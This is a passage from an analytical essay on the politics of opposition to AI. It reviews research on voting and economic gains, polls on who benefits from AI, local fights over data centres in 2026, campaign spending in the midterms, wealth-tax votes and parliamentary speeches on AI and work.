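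Antoniades and colleagues give two explanations. Moderate voters in these places thought the economy was doing well and rewarded President Biden's party for it. AI jobs also attracted educated workers, who tend to vote for Democrats, and their arrival can change a county's vote without anyone changing their mind.

The effect seems too large for AI hiring alone. The Democrats' national share of the vote fell by about 3 points between the two elections, so one extra AI advertisement per thousand would have had to offset that entire fall. A county with many AI vacancies is probably growing in other ways too. The researchers allowed for robots, imports and the pandemic, and used the 2016 and 2020 elections, which came before ChatGPT, as a check. But they can't rule out some other advantage that these counties gained at about the same time.

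The results also can't show whether AI helps the left or the party in power, because the Democrats held the presidency in 2024. If voters reward the governing party for a good economy, growth from AI would help Republicans while they hold the White House, and job losses would hurt them.

Above all, the study measures new jobs in AI, not jobs lost to it, and a county can gain engineers and lose clerks in the same year. Antoniades and colleagues expect that the right could gain if moderate and liberal voters came to see AI as economically harmful. They also cite work by Inglese suggesting that young people, if anything, may be moving left in response to AI. There is little evidence yet for either possibility.

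### Voting in places where AI has cut hiring

The most useful evidence would come from places where employers have stopped hiring for work that AI can do. Job advertisements could show this as well as they show growth in AI jobs. Researchers could look at how counties voted where advertisements for junior clerks, translators or programmers had fallen much faster than advertisements for similar work that AI does badly.

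Studies of how AI job losses affect voting would need to follow individual people as well as places. When a company stops hiring rather than laying people off, the losers are often young people who never got the job, and layoff records omit them. Many will move away to look for work. If left-leaning graduates leave a town, its vote will shift to the right even if nobody who stays has changed their mind. Surveys that follow the same people over time could distinguish voters moving away from voters changing their minds. They could also test whether Kurer's finding holds for AI, by comparing people who lost their jobs with colleagues who kept theirs but now do less skilled work.

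The November 2026 midterm elections already provide votes to study, but Democratic gains in places that had lost jobs could be the usual backlash against the president's party, in this case the Republicans. Primaries would be a better test because all the candidates belong to the same party. If candidates who promised to restrict AI did better where hiring had fallen than where it had held up, anger at the government would not explain the difference. If they did no better, losing work to AI would not yet have turned voters against the technology, even if they oppose it in polls.

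## Whether people resent gains they do not share

People can keep their jobs, pay and pensions and still see others get rich from AI. Anyone who expects a backlash before AI takes many jobs has to show that people in this position will join it. The studies of imports and robots provide little evidence on this, because they covered places and people that lost work. House prices are a closer parallel, because they made some owners rich while others gained nothing, often without anyone losing a job.

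### House prices in the Nordic countries

Someone who bought a typical home in central Copenhagen in 1998 had gained about €400,000 by 2015, after inflation, while a buyer in Næstved, an hour's drive away, had gained €2,400. In *Sheltering Populists*, Ansell, Hjorth and colleagues studied whether gaps like this helped the Danish People's Party, a right-wing populist party whose support grew over the same years.

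They took the results of ten national and European elections in about 1,400 polling districts, with some 3,000 voters each, and matched them to the price per square metre of homes sold nearby. Leaving out the local controls, their equation is

change in the party's vote share = *β* × change in house prices + a shift common to all districts at that election

They estimated *β* at −3.0, meaning that where prices rose by an extra 10,000 kroner (about €1,350) per square metre, the party's vote share was about 3 percentage points lower. For a home of 100 square metres, that price rise is an extra €135,000 or so of wealth. The gap in vote share between districts at the 10th and 90th percentiles of house prices was 5 points, slightly more than the 4.5 points that Colantone and Stanig found for import competition and Brexit.

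After inflation, prices doubled in the tenth of districts where they grew most and fell by 15% in the bottom tenth. The party was about equally popular in both groups at the first two elections, but by the last, its support was almost 10 points higher where prices had fallen.

The estimate barely changed when the researchers controlled for unemployment, income, education, immigration and the mix of local jobs. It also held within the Copenhagen region and in districts where few people moved in or out. The places left behind were not especially poor. Unemployment was almost the same in the cheapest and most expensive tenths of postcodes, and median income differed by only €6,000.

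In Sweden, each extra €1,000 per square metre in property prices lowered support for the Sweden Democrats by one or two percentage points. The effect in Finland was slightly larger but less certain. In Norway it was smaller, and under the strictest test it could be due to chance, perhaps because the Progress Party was an old party that had been in government.

It is less clear that people in Næstved resented people in Copenhagen. Like the trade studies, the equation only compares places, so its result would be the same whether Copenhagen boomed while Næstved stagnated or Copenhagen stagnated while Næstved declined. The party may also have lost support among contented owners in the booming districts rather than gained it among angry owners elsewhere.

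Danish rent controls protected renters from most of the impact of rising prices. In surveys of 6,869 voters, the effect was −3.3 points for owners and −2.5 for renters. If renters did react, people must care about how their area is doing as well as about their own wealth. But the result for renters could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups.

Left-wing parties gained no support where prices lagged. Ansell and colleagues think this is because the populist right speaks for neglected places, while the left talks about poverty and inequality in general. Lagging prices also had little or no link with hostility to immigrants, whereas import competition in Britain was linked to it.

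Research on other countries is less consistent. *Revisiting housing and populism* reports that some studies find more support for populists where housing has become less affordable, and others find less. It suggests the effect depends on where people live and whether they own their home. A study summarised in PoliSciData's *Why Rising House Prices Cheer Brits But Worry Germans* argues that voters interpret a housing boom differently depending on their country's welfare and credit systems.

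AI has mainly raised the price of shares, and these gains are much smaller for most families. A typical American family that owns individual shares holds $30,000 of them, so even a 50% rise would bring it $15,000. If Americans respond as Danish voters did, that is too little to make many people content with the established parties. Share gains also differ more between neighbours than between towns, so they give a party that speaks for neglected places less to campaign on.

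### Bank rescues and central bank purchases

Governments sometimes help owners directly. In October 2008 the US Congress approved $700 billion to rescue the financial system, days after the House of Representatives had voted the plan down. In March 2009 the insurer AIG, which had received more than $170 billion in public support, paid $165 million in bonuses. The bonuses were about a thousandth of AIG's public support, but within days the House voted 328 to 93 to tax them at 90%, though the Senate never passed the bill.

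Some of the anger was aimed at people who were not rich. The Tea Party began to spread in February 2009 after a television commentator, Rick Santelli, attacked a plan to help homeowners who had fallen behind on their mortgages. Two and a half years later, Occupy Wall Street protested against the banks. Both movements objected to undeserved help, though they disagreed about who had received it.

In *Going to Extremes* (2016), Funke, Schularick and Trebesch examined more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870. They found that the far right's share of the vote rose by about 30% on average after a financial crisis (from 10% to 13%, for example), but not after ordinary recessions. Anger at bailouts could explain the difference, but so could heavy debts and slow recoveries.

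Central banks also helped owners after 2008 through quantitative easing, which means creating money to buy bonds. This lowers interest rates and raises the prices of shares and houses. In 2012 the Bank of England acknowledged that the richest 5% of British households held 40% of household financial assets outside pensions. Theresa May, then prime minister, complained in 2016 that "people with assets have got richer" while people without them had suffered. The Bank's researchers later found that the richest had gained most in pounds, but that gains were fairly similar as a proportion of what households already had.

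Quantitative easing probably enriched asset owners far more than AIG's bonuses enriched its staff, but it never caused a comparable outcry. A bonus has a named recipient and an exact amount, whereas few people can trace a rise in their neighbour's house price to a central bank. People may still have reacted to the gains without knowing the cause. Ansell and colleagues associate the later housing boom with quantitative easing, so the policy may have helped populists in places that missed the boom. AI wealth also comes through market prices, but many people can name its biggest winners.

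### Giving people shares to trade

If people resent gains they miss out on, owning shares might change their politics. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo randomly assigned some likely voters to receive Israeli or Palestinian financial assets before the 2015 Israeli election. They rewarded these voters for trading actively for up to seven weeks and sent them no political messages. Compared with people who received no assets, the traders shifted their votes towards parties that supported the peace process. Jha and Shayo rule out a direct financial motive for voting that way.

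In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, Margalit and Shayo (2021) gave people from a national sample in England substantial sums to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in shares moved to the right on questions of merit and personal responsibility. In an earlier version of the study, Margalit and Shayo (2017) report that 62% of participants had never invested in the stock market. Investing made people more likely to credit success to merit rather than luck, and more supportive of privatising national insurance.

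The English result suggests that wider ownership could reduce resentment, even if the gap does not narrow, by persuading people that owners deserve their gains. Wider ownership could also weaken support for taxing those gains. An AI company might therefore benefit politically from giving away shares, so people who think its owners' wealth is undeserved would have reason to distrust the gift.

There are reasons to doubt that a national scheme would have the same effects. Participants in both experiments made their own investment decisions, so they may have changed their minds because they became familiar with markets. If so, a retirement account that nobody looks at would do little to change opinions. More than half of American adults already own some stock, and most of them still dislike AI.

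The experiments also gave small holdings to a few people for a few weeks and left the rest of politics unchanged. If a government gave shares to everyone, parties would argue over who deserved the credit, and people could compare their accounts with a founder's billions. Anyone who received AI shares in October 2026 would soon have seen them lose value.

### Unfair or merely unequal

Starmans, Sheskin and Bloom, in *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies*, argue that there is no evidence that people mind inequality itself. People asked to describe an ideal distribution of wealth choose an unequal one. On this account, they are bothered instead by unfairness, which often accompanies inequality.

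Evonomics' *People don't actually want equality* describes an experiment in which the psychologists Shaw and Olson asked children to divide five erasers between two boys, Dan and Mark, who had done the same work. Most wanted to throw the fifth eraser away rather than give one boy more, even when they could have given it to him in secret. But when they heard that Dan had done more work, they were happy to give him three and Mark two.

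On this view, people can accept very large AI fortunes if they think the owners earned them. The evidence from houses and banks doesn't contradict this, because neither case tests inequality alone. The owner in Copenhagen had done no more to earn a gain than the owner in Næstved, and AIG's staff got bonuses from a company that taxpayers had saved.

People who accept some inequality may still object to the amount they live with. Michael Norton and Dan Ariely reported in 2011 that Americans wanted the richest fifth to own about a third of the country's wealth, when it owned about 84%. Voters also rarely know how someone made a fortune, so they may judge its fairness partly by its size. If so, a large enough gap will seem unfair to them however it arose, and its origin will matter less in politics than in laboratory experiments.

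### Whether AI wealth looks earned

Defenders of the AI companies can say that their founders built products people choose to use, and that early investors could have lost everything. But the companies trained their software on text and pictures that other people made. Gardels argues that productivity gains come from "exploiting the information of the general populace", so the public has a claim to some of the proceeds.

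The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* reports a survey of 1,041 people in 64 countries that asked why AI's benefits should be shared. The most popular reason, at 46%, was that AI draws on shared human knowledge. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. Only 13% said that companies should pay people for using their personal data without consent. But compensation for lost jobs led in Europe, by 41% to 39%, and reached 50% in the Middle East and North Africa.

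The sample was not representative, since two-thirds of respondents were under 35 and all had reliable internet access. But the answers matter for the politics of AI because someone who has lost nothing can still believe she is owed part of a common inheritance. A person who sees payments as compensation has no grounds for claiming them until AI makes her worse off.

People seem to think differently about artists and writers. *UK AI Compass*, a report by the group Diffusion on a YouGov survey of 2,911 British adults, found that 70% wanted AI developers to ask creators for permission and pay them. This doesn't contradict the low figure for personal data, because an illustrator can point to particular pictures, while most people can't say what they contributed.

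Some people distrusted the economy regardless of their views on AI. In an American poll from spring 2026, 64% agreed that things were "rigged for the elite", according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*. People who already believe this may assume that any new fortune is undeserved.

### Who people expect to gain

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports who the British public thinks will receive AI's economic benefits. In the United States, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for The Economist. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) describes a survey of workers, and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers a poll taken shortly before the midterm elections. The table compares their questions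 and results with those of *UK AI Compass*.

| Source | Who and when | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| King's College London | 2,000 UK adults and older teenagers, 16–22 April 2026 | Which view of AI's economic benefits is closest to yours? | 65% mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, 7% shared fairly, 6% mainly to workers who become more productive, 22% don't know |
| *UK AI Compass* | 2,911 UK adults, undated | Who will gain from AI? | 68% billionaires and corporations, 10% ordinary people, 22% not sure |
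| Tech Newsday | US adults, May 2026 | How likely is AI to create economic gains that benefit everyone? | 64% unlikely, 8% very likely |
| Groundwork Collaborative | US workers, published August 2026 | Who will benefit from widespread use of AI at work? | 51% only or mostly owners and executives, 6% mostly or only workers |
| ABC News | US adults, October 2026 | How high is the risk that AI will increase economic inequality? | 54% high |

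The results depend partly on wording. *Artificial Debates*, which appears to cite the same survey as *UK AI Compass*, words the answer as "the wealthiest households and corporations", which is less provocative than "billionaires". Groundwork Collaborative is also an advocacy group with its own views on inequality. But few people in these surveys expect ordinary workers to benefit most. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five American surveys of general opinion of AI and similarly found that wording changed the size of each group, but negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five.

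People elsewhere can be more hopeful. In the Collective Intelligence Project survey, 80% of respondents in sub-Saharan Africa thought AI's benefits were likely to reach their region. Across the whole sample, 59% of financially comfortable people expected to benefit personally, compared with 40% of those who were struggling.

None of the questions in the table measured whether people minded who gained. Someone who expects investors to take most of the money may accept that as how business works. A mid-2026 survey by JUST Capital came closer to measuring resentment. In it, 65% of Americans said everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. But people can want a payment without resenting those who already have money.

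### Resentment or fear

The British survey suggests that fear for themselves is not the only reason people expect unequal gains. Among university students, 34% thought AI would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest, compared with 10% of employers. Yet 57% of students and 58% of employers said the benefits would go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies.

In the American poll, concern about inequality varied much more by party than by income. Two-thirds of Democrats saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality, compared with just over a third of Republicans. People at different income levels gave similar answers. Majorities in every party, age and income group saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. A politician who attacks AI over jobs may therefore reach voters who would not respond to an argument about inequality.

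Polls taken at one moment can't separate resentment from fear well, because many people feel both. But the two motives should lead people to react differently when only one thing changes, as the table shows.

| What changes | If people resent others' gains | If people fear their own loss |
|---|---|---|
| AI share prices fall but hiring does not | They become less hostile | Their views stay the same |
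| A worker gets a firm guarantee of her job and pay | She stays hostile | She becomes less hostile |
| A tax takes money from AI's owners but gives her nothing | She supports it | She has little reason to care |

The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 is only a rough version of the first test, because hiring was also weak and an election campaign was under way. Surveys that followed the same people through those months could still help if they compared workers in exposed jobs with retired people who owned no shares.

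Researchers could make the comparison more cleanly with an experiment. They could describe an AI company and vary separately whether the reader's job was safe, how much the owners had gained and whether the company had paid for the creative work it used. They could then offer the reader a tax that would shrink the owners' fortunes without benefiting anyone else. A reader with a safe job who chose that tax would be acting like the children who threw away the fifth eraser.

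## How opposition has changed AI policy so far

Voters and politicians who turn against AI can restrict the technology, for example by banning data centres or making developers test their software. They can redistribute its gains through taxes and payments. They can also blame someone else, such as immigrants or a foreign government, and leave AI and its owners alone. By December 2026, opponents in the United States had won many restrictions, most of them on data centres, but almost no redistribution aimed at AI's owners.

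It is hard to tell from a record of AI policy whom people blame for losing work to AI. If they blamed immigrants, the result might be a stricter immigration law with nothing in it to show that AI was the cause. In the clearest case of blaming outsiders in 2026, President Trump blamed foreigners for protests against data centres, not for lost jobs. He called the opposition a "China PR thing", which experts considered an exaggeration, according to a PolitiFact article listed in Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026).

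### Projects blocked or delayed

Data Center Watch sells reports on the political risks facing American data centres, so it has some incentive to make those risks look large. It counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed, while another tracker, Relae, counts only cancellations. The table combines figures from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

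| Period | Projects | Planned investment | What the tracker counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 | 75 | about $130 billion | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) |
| April–June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) |
| July–September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion | Cancelled (Relae) |

The number for the first quarter of 2026 roughly matched the number for all of 2025. It then fell by 40% in the second quarter, even though opposition was spreading that year. Developers may have stopped proposing projects in hostile places, or the early months may have been unusual. Relae's count of sixteen cancellations doesn't show which explanation is right because it leaves out delays, but it was more than double the seven of a year earlier. Local governments formally rejected seven of the sixteen projects and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the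 other five.

The dollar figures overstate what the country lost. A delayed project may still go ahead, and a developer who loses one site can look for another.

The number of groups opposing data centres more than doubled in early 2026, to 833 in 49 states (Stan, 2026, *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*). In a Gallup poll in May, seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their own area. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, notes that this opposition had risen by more than 30 points in less than a year and was higher than opposition to a nearby nuclear plant. In a July poll by Politico, reported by Lichtenberg, only 16% thought data centres benefited both their area and the country, and about 60% thought the projects cost more than they gave back.

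### Who pays for the electricity

The same Politico poll found that nearly 60% of Americans believed data centres raised electricity bills, up from 43% in January. The actual effect probably differs from place to place, because it depends on how regulators divide the costs.

A data centre can raise or lower household electricity bills, depending on how much of the grid's cost it covers. Suppose a utility with 500,000 household customers spends $60 million a year on power lines and substations for a data centre. If regulators charge half of that to households, each pays an extra $60 a year. If the data centre pays the full $60 million, plus $50 million a year towards the existing grid, each household could save $100 a year. Even with a fair split, a large new customer can push up the market price of electricity for everyone until new power stations open.

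Politicians have tried to make AI companies pay for the power their data centres use. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reports that the Trump administration drafted a voluntary compact under which the companies would pay the full cost of generating that power. The compact would not settle who pays for the power lines, and it would be hard to enforce because companies could decline to sign.

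### Moratoria and local votes

State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and politicians in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria. These are temporary bans, usually meant to give officials time to write rules. Maine's legislature passed one, but the governor vetoed it.

New York went further. Its legislature passed a one-year moratorium in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul chose to act on her own (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). On 14 July she signed an executive order that pauses state environmental permits for data centres of 50 megawatts or more for up to a year. Axios called it the first statewide moratorium (*N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order*, 2026). The order doesn't affect small data centres, since one that uses 50 megawatts draws about as much electricity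 as 40,000 American homes.

Hochul's press release, carried by WebWire as *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, presents the pause as a way to get better terms. New York was using the restriction to pursue modest redistribution. During the year, officials are to write rules that keep the cost of new power lines off residents' bills and help towns obtain money from developers. Hochul also promised to seek the repeal of sales tax exemptions for very large data centres.

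Republicans have acted too. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered a pause on connecting data centres to the grid and an audit of projects. Some local governments restricted data centres before any developer had proposed one. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium, and Independence County, Arkansas, banned them until 2031 because it was worried about its water supply.

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures related to data centres. They favoured limiting development in 40 of them, approving 27 measures against data centres and defeating 13 in favour (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review of large developments.

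Of the 27 measures that passed, 25 were binding:

- five complete bans
- twelve partial bans, some of which apply only to large data centres
- three six-month moratoria
- five measures that set conditions, such as a further public vote or financial guarantees from the developer

By Bonatesta's list, 21 of the 41 measures were in Ohio, and such votes tend to happen where a project has already caused a dispute, so the results don't represent the country as a whole. They are also less surprising if about seven in ten people oppose a local data centre nearly everywhere, because nearly every town would then vote against one.

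People's reasons for opposing data centers fit more than one view of the backlash. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists electricity costs, land use and local control. Relae found that secrecy also mattered, and Data Center Watch's September briefing mentions anger at agreements that stop officials from discussing a project. People who learn that their council negotiated in secret have a complaint about having no say, even if their bills never rise.

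### Why buildings meet more opposition than share prices

It is easier to campaign against a data centre than against unequal share ownership. A data centre usually needs permission from a council or planning board, which meets on a known date and can refuse it. A few hundred residents can fill the room, and the councillors need their votes. AI has made shareholders trillions of dollars richer, but campaigners against unequal share ownership have no such meeting to attend. They would have to persuade Congress or a state to change the tax system, and they would face opposition from the wealthiest people in the country.

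The timing also helps opponents, who can stop a data centre before anyone depends on it, with little visible loss to themselves. The people who would have gained from it, such as construction workers who might have been hired or customers who might have had cheaper AI, often don't know they missed out. Shareholders, by contrast, already have their gains and will fight to keep them. More than half of American adults own some stock, so many voters would also worry about their own savings.

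Votes against data centres are poor evidence of what people object to most about AI, because people had few other chances to vote on it. Someone who resents AI's owners more than a data centre's noise can still act on that resentment at a planning meeting. The local harms are also easier to notice. Neighbours may hear the fans, lose a view of fields and see any increase in their monthly electricity bills, while people who own no shares get no regular statement of the gains they have missed.

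### Campaign money and the midterms

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest AI network, Leading the Future, raised $140 million to support industry-friendly candidates, according to *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections* (Landymore, 2026). Its backers include co-founders of OpenAI and Palantir. A rival network, Public First, supports candidates who want stronger safety rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's affiliate, Public First Action, so the campaign was partly a contest between AI companies.

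Several accounts describe the results as a defeat for the industry. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, though it had an interest in saying so. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the following morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of the twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

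Most of that money probably came from the crypto industry. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis of campaign records, found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank. The AI industry lost some races in November, but it had largely stayed out of the closest ones.

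Leading the Future and Public First together spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI safety bill. Leading the Future opposed him, and he lost the Democratic primary in June. He said afterwards that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Even if it did, his loss may discourage other legislators from writing similar bills.

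Republican losses are also weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because Republicans lost almost everywhere in 2026. Democrats won control of Congress and gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and it may have in some races. But Data Center Watch found limited evidence in September that the issue consistently decided elections, and The Daily Yonder reported after the vote that data centres had a mixed effect in rural counties.

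In a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio by the advocacy group Guardrails Action, three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate who had accepted money from an AI super PAC. The group campaigns against such money, and few voters ever learn who paid for an advertisement, so the result is better evidence of how voters see AI companies than of how they will vote.

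### California votes on a billionaire tax

Voters had fewer chances to redistribute AI's gains than to restrict data centres. The largest redistribution measure was California's Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The health workers' union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for healthcare. It covered billionaires regardless of how they made their money, but many of the people who have gained most from AI live in California.

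California voters rejected a proposed wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans the state from taxing people's financial assets. Only another public vote can undo the ban, so California is now further from a wealth tax than it was before the campaign.

Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, with large donations from Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The $378 million they spent was small compared with the tax. If the union's estimate was right, raising the chance of defeat by just 0.4 percentage points would have made the spending worthwhile for billionaires as a group. This gives some support to the view that owners can use their wealth to resist the public. But Governor Newsom and the state's main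 teachers' union also opposed the tax, and some voters may have believed the warning that billionaires would leave and stop paying income tax in the state.

Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that Washington voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and that Colorado voters approved higher rates on high earners. California voters also extended a tax on high incomes. But these taxes miss most of the wealth AI has created. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion owes no income tax on the gain until she sells them.

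### What has become law

Sanders has tried to restrict AI at the national level. In March 2026 he and Democratic Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) and less advanced systems with certain warning signs, and would pause the development of advanced AI. That same month, Sanders shared a platform with Steve Bannon to demand a stop to AI. Bannon's support gives the bill publicity but no votes in Congress, because he holds no office.

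The table sorts the main American measures by the form of backlash they represent.

| Measure | Form | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York's pause on large data centres | Restriction | In force under the governor's order |
| 25 binding local measures on data centres | Restriction | Voters approved them in November |
| Maine's statewide moratorium | Restriction | The governor vetoed it |
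| Federal moratorium on new AI data centres | Restriction | Not law |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Restriction | Not law |
| New York's RAISE Act, the safety bill Bores wrote | Restriction | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| Washington and Colorado taxes on high incomes | Redistribution | Voters approved them |
| California's billionaire tax | Redistribution | Voters rejected it |
| California's ban on taxing financial assets | Limits redistribution | Voters approved it |

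State and local governments have made nearly all of these changes. Congress could also act after Democrats take control in January 2027, since some leading House Democrats want a national moratorium. But President Trump, who treats the opposition as foreign propaganda, would still have to sign it into law.

### What politicians say in 33 parliaments

It is unclear whether other countries will follow the American pattern. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, published in September 2026, the political scientists Juliana Chueri and Petter Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation in each language, then used a language model to identify speeches that connected AI with work. The model identified 5,317, or about one in every 285 speeches collected. They checked a sample of 538 speeches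 by hand and found that the model had classified 97.8% of them correctly.

The researchers then recorded what each speaker wanted to do about AI and work, allowing up to two responses per speech.

| Response | Share of all responses mentioned | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement | 55.2% | Investment, infrastructure, help for companies adopting AI |
| Regulation | 21.8% | Safeguards, workers' rights, bans, robot taxes |
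| Training | 20.6% | Teaching workers new skills |
| Compensation | 2.3% | Unemployment benefits, basic income, shorter working hours |

Compensation was rare even though the researchers defined it broadly. However, they counted robot taxes as regulation, and they would have left out a speech about taxing AI fortunes unless it also mentioned work. Still, redistribution seems to be as marginal in other parliaments as it has been in American AI policy.

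The largest topic within regulation was copyright and protection for artists and the media, at 36%, ahead of safeguards against losing work, at 27%. Rules on how employers use AI to manage staff made up only 13%.

Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI was a threat. Among radical left speeches that took a clear view, about nine in ten described AI as a threat to work, and these parties most often responded by calling for regulation. Greens also leaned towards seeing AI as a threat, but mentioned enablement about as often as regulation. Social democrats described threats and opportunities about equally often, and on balance favoured enablement. Among liberals, conservatives and Christian democrats, more than 80% of speeches that took a clear view described AI as an opportunity.

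The radical right sided with these mainstream parties. This is unexpected because the research on robots found that workers exposed to automation moved towards the radical right. Radical-right parties could appeal to people who fear AI, but so far most have talked about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind. In the United States, however, Bannon and Josh Hawley have attacked the AI industry from the right. An alliance between the populist left and right against AI may therefore be limited to the United States for now.

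The study is a weaker guide to whether other countries will have a backlash. By its measure, American politicians were among the most positive about AI, yet the country has had a large backlash in its towns and states. Speeches in Congress gave little sign of it. The study examined only national parliaments, and it excluded speeches about a data centre's water or electricity unless they also dealt with work. It also ended three months before New York's moratorium. Similar disputes could be growing in Irish or Chilean towns without appearing in these figures.

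Governing parties were more positive about AI than opposition parties, even after adjusting for ideology. If being in office is part of the reason, a party that campaigns against AI may soften its views once it governs and has to fund schools and hospitals.

### The case that a backlash does harm

A City Journal essay opposes the backlash on economic grounds, arguing that AI brings the largest benefits to people with the fewest advantages. In one study it cites, customer service staff who used an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems per hour. The least experienced improved by 34%, while the best hardly improved. Moratoria and punitive taxes would slow the spread of such tools, and the essay argues that a society can't share out prosperity "it has failed to generate".

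Dario Amodei predicted in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. If he is even partly right, people would die because of delays to AI. For example, if AI led to a treatment that saves 50,000 people a year, getting it two years later would mean 100,000 avoidable deaths, and the families would never know that a moratorium was partly to blame.

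How much harm the backlash does depends on whether blocked projects go elsewhere. If opponents stop a tenth of planned data centres and developers quickly build nine-tenths of those elsewhere in the country, the country loses 1% of its planned computing power. If developers can't find other sites, it loses 10%. People in the industry sometimes say that local bans only move construction elsewhere, and sometimes that opposition is holding back the whole economy, but the more construction moves, the less opposition holds back the economy.

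Higher output does not guarantee higher pay. A customer service worker who solves a third more problems may get a raise, or her employer may need fewer people like her. Apollo found that pay growth slowed most for the lowest-paid workers in jobs exposed to AI, which suggests that employers have kept much of the benefit. Those workers would lose little in the short run if AI spread more slowly, but they would lose as much as anyone if the slowdown delayed a medical cure.

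### The case that it corrects an unfair bargain

Defenders of the opposition can say that it gives people bargaining power they lacked. Suppose a data centre would be worth $100 million to its developer and would cost its neighbours $10 million in noise, higher bills and lost land. The developer can build it and pay the neighbours nothing if they have no say, but has to offer them something if they have a veto. Any payment between $10 million and $100 million would leave both sides better off.

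In the same example, opposition goes too far if the town bans the project and refuses to negotiate. The neighbours avoid a cost of $10 million, but everyone together is $90 million worse off. Of the 25 binding measures that voters approved in November, 20 were bans or moratoria, and five set conditions under which a developer could build. New York's pause looks more like bargaining, because the state plans to lift it once it has written its rules. A ban can also be an opening position, since a town that has refused one developer may get a much better offer from the next.

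Some residents may not want to negotiate at any price. In the Swiss village that was a possible site for nuclear waste, support fell by half when researchers offered compensation. People may react the same way to a data centre if they feel that a company is trying to buy them off. Their refusal is wasteful only if money could have made up for what they would lose.

### Whether blocking buildings changes who gains

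Even a good deal over a data centre brings the town money from the developer but doesn't change who owns AI. Perry, Ohio, for example, now requires financial guarantees from developers who want certain tax breaks. These guarantees protect Perry if a project fails, but they don't give it a stake in the project. Local deals also don't help people elsewhere. A translator in Chicago who has lost half her income gets nothing from an agreement between a technology company and a village in Ohio.

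Opposition could reduce the owners' wealth without transferring any of it. Some investors sold AI shares in November partly because they expected a Democratic Congress to slow construction. But restrictions can also make some owners richer. If new data centres become hard to build, companies that already have them can charge more for computing power, much as strict planning rules raise the value of existing houses. Large companies can also pay for lawyers and withstand long delays more easily than a new competitor. A backlash against data centres could therefore leave the AI industry smaller but even more concentrated.

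Opposition to data centres could still affect ownership indirectly. If towns and states made building difficult enough, AI companies might accept a national tax or give the public shares in return for permission to build. That deal would need a government that could both grant permission and collect the tax. At present a town can refuse a data centre but can't tax the company's worldwide profits, and it has little reason to hold out for the benefit of people elsewhere.

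### Whether anger produces good safety rules

Many people who want stricter rules for AI worry about dangers other than inequality, such as criminals using it to make weapons or companies losing control of it. They might hope that public anger will help them. In a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found that people prefer rules that put safety ahead of innovation. Respondents chose between pairs of proposed rules. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government or the companies themselves, and applied either nationally or internationally. Respondents chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, and this difference was about four times as large as the difference for either of the other features.

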